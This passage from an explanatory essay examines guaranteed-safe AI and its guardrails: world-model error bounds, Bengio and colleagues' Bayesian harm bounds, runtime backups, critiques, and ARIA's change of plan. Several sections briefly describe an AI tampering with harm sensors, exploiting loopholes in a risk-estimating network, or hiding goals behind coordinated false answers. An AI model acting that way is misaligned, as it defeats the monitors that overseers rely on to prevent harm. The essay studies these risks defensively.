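On The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann described the world model as conceptually separate from the AI system it helps to check. The model's error rate still depends on that system, because the AI's actions determine which of the model's predictions matter.

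Suppose engineers measure ε = 0.000001 under a cautious policy and then deploy one that visits some states and actions up to 100 times as often. By the rule for average errors, ε could be as high as 0.0001 under the new policy. The guarantee for 10,000 steps then falls from 99% to 37%, or to zero if the engineers know only the average error rate. If the new policy leads to states or actions that never occurred under the cautious one, the measurement gives no bound, as with the aggressive controller in the delay example.

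The error rate can also change while the policy stays the same. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles safely, until other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. They argue that developers should assume changes of this kind, since powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. To use the formula safely, engineers need a bound on ε that holds for every state and action the new policy can reach, and tests under the old policy can't provide that bound.

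### Keeping several theories

A guaranteed-safe AI system can use a probability distribution over many world models instead of one model with an error rate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses such a distribution to bound the probability that an action causes harm. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both this paper and the guaranteed-safe AI proposal.

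In Bengio and colleagues' framework, a theory assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations, and to harm after each action. Each theory starts with a prior weight. As data arrive, its weight becomes proportional to the prior weight times the probability the theory assigned to the data. They compare the theories to a committee whose members all hold views compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only this member sees, but the committee can't underestimate the danger if it always adopts its most alarming prediction.

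Suppose that under one theory the car brakes at 6 m/s² on every road. Under a second theory, which has a prior weight of 1%, it brakes at 6 m/s² on dry roads and 4.5 m/s² on wet ones. After 1,000 stops on dry roads, the weights are still 99% and 1%, because both theories fit those stops equally well. Now the car is travelling at 20 m/s on a wet road, 40 m from a wall. If it brakes now, the probability of a crash is 1% under the weighted average of the two theories and 100% under the second, more pessimistic theory. A guardrail that blocks actions with more than a 5% risk would allow the car to wait until this point to brake if it used the average, but not if it used the more pessimistic theory.

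A committee that listened to every conceivable theory would block everything, so Bengio and colleagues keep only the plausible ones. They rank the theories by weight, and keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories above it. Let *P*\* be the prior weight of the true theory and δ the probability of failure that engineers accept. If α is less than δ*P*\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

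true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

The proof shows that the true theory is unlikely to lose much of its weight. When the data come from the true theory, one divided by its weight doesn't increase on average from one observation to the next. Its chance of ever growing 20-fold is therefore at most 1 in 20, like that of a gambler's money when the bets are at best fair. In the same way, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ*P*\*. Since δ*P*\* is more than α and the weights never add up to more than 1, the true theory stays among those kept.

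This bound has advantages over the ones from control. The observations needn't be independent, and the bound covers every action an AI might propose, including ones that no earlier policy took. Each theory also applies to the whole sequence of observations, so a robot's constant drift stays constant. Wicker and colleagues drew new weights for their Bayesian networks at every step, so such a drift would partly cancel out.

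Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations, which uses only the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. The bound holds once there are enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much is enough. It also requires any two theories to make different predictions about the data, and the two braking theories don't if all the data come from dry roads. If the first theory gave a 2% chance of a crash for other reasons, its product would be 0.0198, compared with 0.01 for the rival theory, and the bound would use the theory that leaves out wet roads.

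### A true theory with little weight

Nobody knows the prior weight of the true theory, so engineers have to guess how small α must be. If that weight is 1% and they accept a 5% probability of failure, α must be below 0.05%, so a theory with a weight of only 0.05% can block an action.

For a theory of the whole world, the prior weight would be far smaller. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an earlier post by Bengio, suggests a prior that halves with every bit needed to write a theory down. A theory of 100 bits, the length of about a dozen typed characters, would have a weight of roughly 10⁻³⁰. If engineers made α small enough to be sure of keeping such a theory, they would also have to keep so many far-fetched ones that some theory would probably predict harm from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues list this excess caution as an open problem. One idea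 they mention is to let the AI learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

Bengio and colleagues measured the trade-off on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has up to ten features, and its reward is the number of those features that are on a hidden list, plus random noise. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a limit, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. The 1,024 possible lists are the theories, all with the same prior weight, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00005. Each game lasts at most 25 pulls, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

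With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed similarly to a guardrail based on the weighted average. For large α, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly because it overstated the risk of fairly harmless arms. For arms with a 50% chance of an explosion, it usually understated the risk, so the good overall rate, like a surrogate's average accuracy, did not reveal errors in the cases that mattered for safety.

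Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list allowed many explosions when the limit was a 10% risk per pull. Over 25 pulls that each carry a 10% risk, the probability of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. A limit on the risk of each action has to become stricter as the number of actions grows, for the same reason that ε has to shrink as *n* grows.

### When the true theory is missing

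The hidden list was always among the 1,024 theories, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if the true theory is missing. Bengio and colleagues examine this case with an example like a coin toss. Suppose each use of a machine causes harm with probability 50%, but the only theories available give 10% and 90%, with equal prior weight. Each harmless use multiplies the odds in favour of the 10% theory by nine, and each harmful use divides them by nine.

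Once there have been three more harmless uses than harmful ones, the odds are 729 to 1 in favor of the 10% theory. If α is 0.01, the rule then drops the 90% theory and bounds the risk at 10%, when the true risk is 50%. More data don't help, because the difference between the numbers of harmless and harmful uses is a random walk, with a standard deviation of 100 after 10,000 uses. Nearly all the probability is almost always on one of the two false theories, and which one keeps changing.

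Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the weight still moves to the available theories closest to the truth, as measured by how well they predict the data. But a theory can predict ordinary data well while badly understating a rare harm. A list of theories that includes none about wet roads fails in the same way as an interval that engineers measured only on dry asphalt. Bengio and colleagues hope that later versions can work with partial explanations, so that no single theory has to describe everything correctly.

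A theory can also be wrong about what the sensors record. Suppose the true theory predicts harm, while a rival predicts only whether the system records harm. As long as the recording works, the data can't distinguish them. If an AI tampers with the recording, the new data will show no harm, which favours the rival over the true theory. A small enough α very probably keeps both theories under consideration until the first attempt at tampering, so a guardrail that counts tampering as harm may be able to block that attempt.

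### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea in its plan for a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system generates theories of cause and effect and weights them by how simple they are and how well they explain the data. Another part, a neural network called the inference machine, answers questions by approximating the weighted average of the theories' answers. The system is meant to have no goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the predicted probability of harm is above a threshold.

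The averaging is partly meant to prevent model exploitation. Bengio and colleagues warn that an optimiser can exploit an overconfident model by finding "false treasures" that don't exist in reality. A plan that works under only one of many plausible theories scores poorly on average. But averaging also weakens warnings, as in the car example, where it reduced a certain crash to a risk of 1%. It also doesn't protect against an error that all the theories share, just as UNISafe's ensemble didn't in the slippery zone.

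Bengio and colleagues expect the inference machine to become more accurate as it gets more computing power. It approaches the exact weighted average of the theories, so more computation can't supply a missing theory or data that nobody collected. With limited computing power, the weights themselves can be wrong. If a theory is very slow to compute, the network may underestimate how well it explains the data and give more weight to an approximation that needs less computation. For large molecules, the rules of chemistry would get more weight than quantum physics for this reason. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such approximations may be valid only within specific domains, so the approximations need a valid region just as a surrogate does.

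The 2024 theorem assumes exact weights. The paper lists approximation error as another open problem, particularly how to ensure that an AI proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the network that estimates the risk.

The latest version addresses a different danger, that the predictor itself might develop hidden goals and give false answers to achieve them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) separates claims from facts in the training data. The predictor would treat the sentence "the dam is safe" in a report as evidence that someone wrote it, and would estimate separately whether the dam is safe. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers.

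Before releasing an answer, a guardrail compares the predicted probability *p* of harm with and without the release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by more than a set amount. Doubling a small risk raises the log-odds by about 0.7, whether the risk goes from 1% to 2% or from one in a million to two in a million.

A dangerous predictor could get past this guardrail only by understating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are very rare among those that training could produce. They prove that training is unlikely to produce one if they are that rare and nothing in the training favours them. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement by LawZero, the non-profit behind the work, presents the result as a formal safety case.

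Most of the failures described in earlier sections fall outside that case. The theorem measures harm by the predictions of the ideal weighted average, not by what happens in the world, and the paper excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The failures involving missing LiDAR beams and the car that was faster than its model predicted in the slippery zone occurred because the model had not been trained on the relevant conditions, not because of a hidden goal or coordinated deception.

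Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics could be used to build an agent with guarantees. If such an agent searches for the best action its model permits, its developers will also have to show that the search doesn't favour actions whose harm the model underestimates.

### Sets of human behaviour

Many world models will have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable, and note that such a model would itself be a general AI. They suggest using a nondeterministic model instead, which contains a set of possible behaviours for each person without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to prove safety for all of these behaviours.

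Suppose a pedestrian stands 1.5 m from the path of an approaching car, and the specification requires that the car never be moving while the pedestrian is in its path. If the model allows the pedestrian to run at up to 3 m/s in any direction, the pedestrian can reach the path in half a second. A car that reacts instantly and brakes at 5.5 m/s² can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 2.75 m/s (10 km/h) or less. At any higher speed, the pedestrian could step in front of the car while it is still moving, so the proof fails. If engineers assume that pedestrians move at no more than 1 m/s, the limit rises to 8.25 m/s (30 km/h), but the proof no longer covers a child who runs into the road.

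Julian and Kochenderfer's proof also failed when they allowed for pilots who responded more strongly or more slowly. They fixed the problem for slow pilots by changing the collision-avoidance system. Allowing for nondeterminism can therefore lead to a better controller, but designers must often choose between a very restrictive controller and a narrower assumption about how people behave.

The proofs become even harder with several people. The worst case includes all the pedestrians and drivers on a street acting together, as if they knew the car's plan and wanted a collision. This assumption is far too cautious for ordinary traffic, but one advantage over a measured error rate is that it doesn't depend on the policy. If the set contains everything people can do, it also contains whatever a persuasive AI could get them to do.

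As a compromise, Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition allows the model to give a set of probability distributions for the next state. For example, engineers might assume that a pedestrian steps out with a probability of at most 0.1% each time a car passes, whatever happened before. The verifier uses the worst value, so over 1,000 passes the probability that someone steps out could be as high as 63%. This makes proofs easier, but the 0.1% is again a measurement of how people behave around today's cars, and it may not hold for future ones.

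### Models derived from physics

At level 4 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, a formal proof shows that the world model is a sound abstraction of physical laws. An abstraction groups many physical states into one coarser state. It is sound if, whenever the physical system can move from one state to another, the model allows a move from the coarse state that includes the first to a coarse state that includes the second. So if the model can't reach any coarse state that includes an unsafe physical state, the physical system can't reach an unsafe state either.

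Suppose the braking car's coarse states are speed bands 1 m/s wide, and its braking rate is between 5.5 and 6.5 m/s². After one second, a car that started in the band from 19 to 20 m/s is travelling at 12.5 to 14.5 m/s. A sound model must therefore permit all three bands between 12 and 15 m/s. Permitting only the middle band would be unsound, because it would leave out a car that starts at 20 m/s and brakes at 5.5 m/s². Julian and Kochenderfer's cells work on this principle, and Mathiesen and colleagues prove a similar relation between a neural network and the equations it approximates.

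In those cases engineers prove soundness relative to written equations. At level 4 the equations would be the basic laws of physics, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider completely accurate in certain domains. The specification would also have to require the system to stay within those domains. They expect the computation to be immense and suggest building the model in layers, as scientists do when they describe a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms.

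Even perfect laws don't make a model complete. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that we can't work out from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that also depends on facts about human cells, which someone has to infer from data. The physics of friction may determine how a given tyre grips a given surface, but not whether there is ice around the next bend. In Ivanov and colleagues' hallway, a model derived from optics would have needed to include how shiny the walls were. Deriving a model from physics removes the doubt about the laws of motion, but engineers still have to measure the starting state and the surroundings.

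Small devices with clear boundaries are easier, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sensors that are certain to detect tampering and then erase their secret keys. They also note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In one well-known attack, a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits in the neighbouring row flip. A model in which a bit keeps its value until a program overwrites it is not a sound abstraction of that chip.

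### Guarantees for every possible world

A guarantee at level 5 needs no assumptions about the world, so no model error can invalidate it, but it can cover only properties that don't depend on the world. For example, the braking controller commands full braking in every world, but whether the car stops in time depends on the world.

The same limit applies to one of Dalrymple and colleagues' suggested early applications, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. A proof that holds in every possible world can show that the control program rejects every sequence on a list. But engineers need a model of the synthesiser to conclude that it won't make a rejected sequence, and knowledge of biology to decide which sequences belong on the list.

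The table matches each allowance with its closest counterpart in control and the assumption that both need.

| Allowance for model error | Counterpart in control | Shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of error at each step | Gupta and Hwang's box of three standard deviations | The tests represent the states and actions that the deployed policy will reach |
| Distribution over theories | Wicker and colleagues' Bayesian neural networks | The prior gives enough weight to a theory that is right about the harm |
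| Set of human behaviours | Julian and Kochenderfer's range of pilot responses | The set contains everything that people will do |
| Sound abstraction of physics | Mathiesen and colleagues' certified approximations | The underlying equations hold, and the starting state and surroundings are within the assumed limits |
| Guarantee for every possible world | Proof about the controller's outputs alone | The proved property is enough to prevent harm |
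| Monitoring with a backup system | Runtime monitor with a fallback | The alarm comes while the fallback can still prevent harm |

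## World models for open-ended settings

Each assumption in that table is easier to defend for a car than for an AI system that can write to anyone, buy things and run its own programs. Suppose a hospital wants software to keep its pharmacy stocked. In a narrow version, a controller decides every day how many packs of each of 200 drugs to order from approved suppliers. In an open-ended version, a general assistant does the same task with an email account, a budget and permission to write code. A control engineer could attempt a safety proof for the controller, but would have difficulty with almost every step of a proof for the assistant.

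### Where the control proof breaks down

A control proof begins with a fixed list of state variables, which for the ordering controller could be stock levels, open orders and delivery times. The assistant can also affect a supplier's finances, a nurse's trust in the stock records, and a program that didn't exist until the assistant wrote it. If the model leaves out something that matters, two situations that look identical in the model can end differently, as with the car whose model had no variable for the road surface. Car engineers can treat many omitted influences, such as wind, as small disturbances because physics limits their force, but no similar limit applies to the effects of an email. The verifier can still prove that every plant whose errors lie in *W* is safe, but the engineers can't find a useful *W* that contains the real errors.

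The proof also has to show that the closed loop never leaves the valid region. Engineers do this by induction, showing that if the state is in the region now, it will still be there after the next step. They can limit the ordering controller to 500 packs per order and to suppliers whose deliveries they have recorded. For the assistant, they would have to decide whether a message to a stranger lies inside the region, and the induction fails without a boundary they can check. Knuth and colleagues' bound uses the distance to the nearest recorded situation, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two emails that limits how differently people will react to them, because changing one word can turn an enquiry into an order.

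Estimating *W* requires comparing predictions with outcomes. The pharmacy can count its packs, but it may never find out whether the assistant's advice harmed a patient. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. To formalise that rule, developers would need a very detailed world model, because the harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation. They could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a black-box network. A measurable stand-in, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until a system optimises for it, for example by making it harder to complain.

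Some specifications refer to outcomes that nobody can observe even in principle. Dalrymple gives an example that allows at most a one in 10,000 probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. In any real case the AI either acts or does nothing, so engineers see only one of the two outcomes and depend on the model for the other. Randomised trials can estimate the average difference over many similar cases, but they can't do this for a decision that comes up only once.

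Finally, engineers check a control proof by running the plant. If the ordering controller makes a mistake on one ward, a pharmacist can borrow a few packs from another. But if the assistant's plan might release a pathogen or disable a power grid, nobody can try it out to check the model. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out even fairly rare failures takes thousands of such trials. Without these trials, errors from all the earlier steps stay hidden until they do damage.

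These conditions can fail partially, as they already do for the car, which shares the road with people, and for the ordering controller, which deals with suppliers who have their own interests. People also cause another difficulty, which economists studied long before anyone tried to verify an AI.

### People who respond to the policy

A plant reacts to the actions it receives, but people also react to the rule used to choose those actions. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made this point in criticising the statistical models governments used to compare economic policies, and economists now call it the Lucas critique.

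For a simple version, suppose that in some country, in per cent,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 · (inflation − expected inflation).

For years people expect inflation of 2%, and actual inflation varies around that figure. A statistician who has no data on expectations fits the line

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 · inflation,

which matches every observation exactly. According to this line, the government can lower unemployment to 3% by raising inflation to 6%. But once people notice the new policy and expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%. The model had no error at all in the old data, and under the new policy it is off by two percentage points.

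In control notation, the next state becomes *f*_π(*x*, *u*) instead of *f*(*x*, *u*), because the policy π changes how people respond to the same action in the same state. Suppose the hospital's assistant pays more whenever stocks run low. Suppliers who notice this may begin to deliver late, so the same order at the same stock level can arrive a week later than it did last year. An error set that engineers measured under the old policy then no longer contains the real errors, so the premise about the real plant fails even though every state and action lies inside the old valid region.

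More data from the old policy wouldn't help, and a short trial of the new one might not either. In the delay example from the section on error bounds, the aggressive controller became unstable within a few steps, so a short test would have exposed the error. But suppliers may need months to notice a new ordering rule, and a trial that ends before then can produce excellent results.

Lucas's remedy was to model how people form expectations and make decisions, then work out how they would behave under a new policy. For the hospital, this means the plant model must include the suppliers' aims and what they know about the assistant. A cruder alternative is a nondeterministic model, which could allow any delivery date up to the contractual deadline, whatever the suppliers' reasons. The hospital would then have to hold enough stock for the worst case. This works for deliveries because a contract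 limits how late they can be, but few other reactions to an open-ended assistant have such a limit.

### Does a world model solve the problem or move it?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that guaranteed-safe AI moves the safety problem rather than solving it, because its developers still have to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing the harms they are worried about and asking directly why each would or wouldn't happen.

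Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to show that an AI meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure by other means that it does.

Threat modelling does rely on such beliefs, for example about what an attacker can do. But the second part of the answer is about ensuring safety, which Hatfield-Dodds doesn't promise. A hospital that revokes the assistant's access to opioid orders has removed one danger without modelling anything else, though it can't quantify the danger that remains. Developers with a world model can calculate a figure for that danger, but if the model is wrong, the figure may make people overconfident.

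Explicit assumptions make review easier. A pharmacist who reads "deliveries take at most five days" can object that they took nine last winter. The assumption that nothing outside the model matters is harder to review because it isn't written down for anyone to dispute. In an open-ended setting, this assumption is often the most likely to be false.

Hatfield-Dodds also considers the AI itself too large to verify. Even a small model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Many proofs also treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers, which he says makes their conclusions irrelevant. The objection to verifying the AI has a better answer than the one about the world model, because Dalrymple and colleagues allow the verifier to check the AI's output instead. The hospital could check each proposed order against its limits without knowing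 how the assistant chose it. Dalrymple also planned to train a separate controller that would be easier to verify. Both approaches avoid a proof about the large model's weights, but they still need a model of what happens after the order is issued.

### The rules and the starting conditions

Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues that the necessary models of the physical and living world are out of reach in the near term. One of his examples is proving that a newly designed virus is harmless to people. He thinks a precise prediction would require simulating the virus in a human body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one specially simplified cell.

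A simulation also needs a starting state, and Dickson points to a project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes, and the result would describe only one person. He also notes that engineers who already use formal verification claim much less. The lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars had proofs about its software, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed.

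Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI proposal, replies that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everyday phenomena, and that engineers have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits. Others doubt that the fundamental laws and the engineering models connect so neatly. In practice, they say, scientists use different approximations for each problem and find them through measurement. On either view, the hospital could not use physics to predict how a supplier will answer an email.

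Omohundro's stronger argument is that engineers can build systems whose safety is easy to prove, rather than having to verify whatever system they are given. He agrees that the rarity of such proofs today reflects real obstacles, but he expects AI to make proofs both more necessary and much easier to produce. AI will give attackers much greater abilities, he argues, so society will need stronger protection. He cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026.

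Stronger attackers make a proof more valuable but no easier to produce. They may also make it harder to rely on, because they will search for places where the physical system departs from the model. Proofs that took less work to produce would help with everything the verifier does, letting engineers use larger models and smaller cells and avoid some of the inconclusive results described earlier. But a better theorem prover doesn't provide data about the world, such as how long deliveries take in winter. An AI that also runs experiments could help collect that data, as long as the experiments are safe.

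Dickson's example is so demanding partly because the question is so broad. Someone would have to know a great deal about the human body to decide whether an arbitrary virus is harmless. A narrower question is whether a machine will refuse everything except 500 approved sequences. That can be answered without simulating a body, although biologists must have judged those sequences safe. Coarse models are therefore possible in many cases where accurate ones aren't. The dispute is then about how much usefulness people will give up, since the machine would also refuse a new vaccine.

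### One plan or every plan

Dalrymple and colleagues have another answer to the claim that the world is too complex to model. Many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably. If an AI can do that, they say, it is reasonable to assume that sufficiently accurate world models are possible.

This argument overlooks that the AI needs a model that is right about only one plan, while the verifier needs one that is right about every plan it might approve. For example, a saboteur who wants a braking car to hit a wall only needs to know that the road will be wet on Tuesday, but a safety engineer needs to know how the car brakes on every road it will use.

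Suppose a model has a 99% chance of being right about each of 1,000 possible plans, independently. An AI that can identify which predictions are well supported can pick a plan that will almost certainly work. But the probability that the model is right about all 1,000 plans is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A model can therefore be excellent for carrying out one plan even if it is nearly useless for guaranteeing safety across all of them.

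An AI can also succeed reliably without predicting much. Feedback can make up for a poor model, and some plans work in almost any circumstances. A thief who tries every car door on a long street doesn't need to know which car is unlocked. Many accidents involve no plan to cause harm, so an AI could be dangerous even if no one can predict the danger.

Even if an AI has an accurate model, the verifier may not be able to use it. The knowledge could be spread over billions of parameters in a form that nobody can audit. The model might also not exist until the dangerous AI does, and the verifier should be in place before then.

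A verifier doesn't need to predict the outcome of every plan accurately, because it can reject plans whose outcomes it can't predict. It could also require the AI to submit the evidence and model needed to check each plan. If the AI can reliably predict a plan's outcome, it may be able to supply both. Engineers would have to guard against model exploitation, since the AI chooses both the plan and the evidence. A verifier that approves only predictable plans also limits the AI to settings that people can model well. Developers can do this more simply by choosing such a setting before they build the system.

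### Bounded domains with a backup

Dalrymple's criteria for early applications describe domains where a control proof has a chance of succeeding. Scientists should already broadly understand the process, and engineers should be able to measure it in enough detail. Small differences in the starting state shouldn't make the result unpredictable. There should be an existing controller to compare with, and the problem should come in sizes from almost trivial to larger than anyone can handle today. A good application is hard mainly because it has many interacting parts.

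Dalrymple and colleagues sketch how this would work for a self-driving car. The world model is a set of scenarios describing the road, the weather, the other road users and the car's own components. Within these scenarios, the car follows a ranked set of rules. Monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold and, where possible, react before an assumption fails. A backup system then takes over, which has to satisfy fewer requirements but under weaker assumptions about the world. For example, the main system might have to obey every traffic law in dry weather, while the backup only has to stop without hitting anything, in dry or wet weather.

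As with the monitors and fallbacks described earlier, the alarm has to come in time for the backup to take over, and the backup needs its own safety proof. Engineers also have to prove that the main system is safe within the scenarios.

In the black-box simplex architecture, one of the arrangements Dalrymple describes, engineers don't have to prove that the main system is safe. Before each action, a verifier checks whether a backup system could still reach a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over immediately, since the previous check showed that it could recover from the current state.

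Suppose the car from the earlier sections drives towards the wall at 20 m/s, and the verifier runs this check once a second. The backup brakes at 4.5 m/s² or more, so it needs at most 44.4 m to stop. At 100 m from the wall, the main system proposes to keep going. That would leave 80 m, which is enough for the backup to stop, so the verifier allows it. At 80 m it allows another second, which leaves 60 m. At 60 m, one more second would leave only 40 m, so the check fails and the backup stops the car with at least 15.6 m to spare. By induction, the car is safe however badly the main system behaves.

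This means the world model only has to predict one step of whatever the main system proposes, followed by the behaviour of a simple backup. The main system could be an AI of any size. But the argument only works if there is a safe state to return to. For the ordering controller, the backup could be a standing order that keeps every drug in stock at some extra cost. The assistant has no such backup, because switching it off doesn't recall emails it has sent or stop a program it has installed on another computer.

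A bounded domain also needs a boundary that holds in practice. If the ordering controller can only output 200 numbers, each between 0 and 500, people can work out the most it could order. They can no longer do this if someone connects it to other software. Hatfield-Dodds points out that a user can ask an AI tool for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, and run the answers in a loop. This turns the tool into an agent without changing the tool itself. A certificate for a bounded domain therefore depends on what users can do with the system, and engineers have to enforce the boundary as carefully as they verify the controller.

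### ARIA's change of course

The British agency ARIA has backed Safeguarded AI, the programme that grew out of Dalrymple's thesis, with £59 million. The original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a safeguard that lets an AI act only after checking a proof that its actions meet the specification in the world model. ARIA wanted to test this in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, and show that it works better than existing methods, but it has since changed most of the plan.

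| Part of the programme | Plan in early 2024 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | International agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Making society more resilient, starting with secure software |
| Machine learning | £18 million to adapt AI models for world modelling, proof search and verifiable control | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Tools | A language and proof checker for world models and specifications | A broader open-source toolkit that also covers software and hardware |
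| Applications | AI control and decision support for physical systems | Cybersecurity first, with the planned second round for physical systems dropped |

ARIA stopped the machine learning part in late 2025, shortly before applications for its main phase were due to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would probably have selected no team. AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought many of the abilities the programme was meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. The cancelled work included research on AI that helps scientists write world models. HASH, a start-up in the programme, says it still considers this research important and continues to invest in it.

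ARIA changed the applications for a different reason. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than giving people access to a general chatbot. By the programme's own account, rapid progress disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised thesis of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA dropped the physical applications because of the speed of AI progress and politics, not because a world model had failed. As a result, the programme hasn't carried out the test that would show whether a world model works.

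The programme has produced groundwork so far. ARIA funded more than 20 theory projects, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. HASH leads a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, a problem close to the hospital's. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes, and looked for the most promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test products. ARIA's summary of the project doesn't mention a deployed controller with a quantitative safety guarantee.

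ARIA is also funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further call for proposals, which opened in September 2026, covers software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs under stated assumptions. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each verified system. Like driving a verified car in a real hallway, these attacks can expose a false assumption behind the proof.

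Cybersecurity suits this approach well. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The firewall's code is known exactly, and a proof can cover any sequence of bytes an attacker might send, so engineers don't have to predict what attackers will do. In an American military research programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The remaining assumptions mostly concern the hardware and whether the specification covers everything that matters.

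Protecting the whole world from a program is much harder than protecting one known program from the world, even if only software is involved. A participant in the debate between Dickson and Omohundro described a program whose ordinary-looking requests happen to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To prove that the program can't do this, engineers would need a model of that server and of every other system the program might contact, which makes the problem open-ended. Protecting one known program is a bounded problem, so a successful firewall would be strong evidence that this kind of protection can be proved, but weak evidence about learned world models.

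Ammann's thesis still includes physical systems and scientific models among its later goals. For fields such as epidemiology and climate, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A verifier could then show that an epidemic model doesn't contradict itself or its stated evidence, but not that its forecasts are right. Ammann also recognises that the recipient of a proof needs a reason to believe that it describes the system in front of them. Dickson had made the same objection about DNA synthesisers, since a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine has the circuits that the proof describes.

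### World models that grow with the agent

The 2026 proposal for verifiable foundation world models, mentioned in the opening section, differs from ARIA's in that learning and verification would both continue as the environment changes. When an agent meets something new, it would revise both its predictive model and the symbolic model that the verifier uses, and the verifier would run again.

This would help with two of the losses described above. The list of state variables could grow, so a new supplier or a new drug wouldn't make the model obsolete, and the valid region could grow with the agent's experience. It would also suit settings where people respond to the policy, provided the model learns faster than their behaviour changes. Until the model is updated, the old certificate can be false. If in March suppliers begin delivering late, and the agent doesn't notice until May, the hospital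 relies on a wrong model for two months.

The agent's own learning causes a similar problem, because each update can change the policy and invalidate the measured error. For an unknown supplier, the hospital can allow one small order of a drug it has plenty of and use the result to update the model. Such a trial isn't possible for an action whose first failure could be catastrophic, so the agent would have to avoid the action or rely on knowledge from another source.
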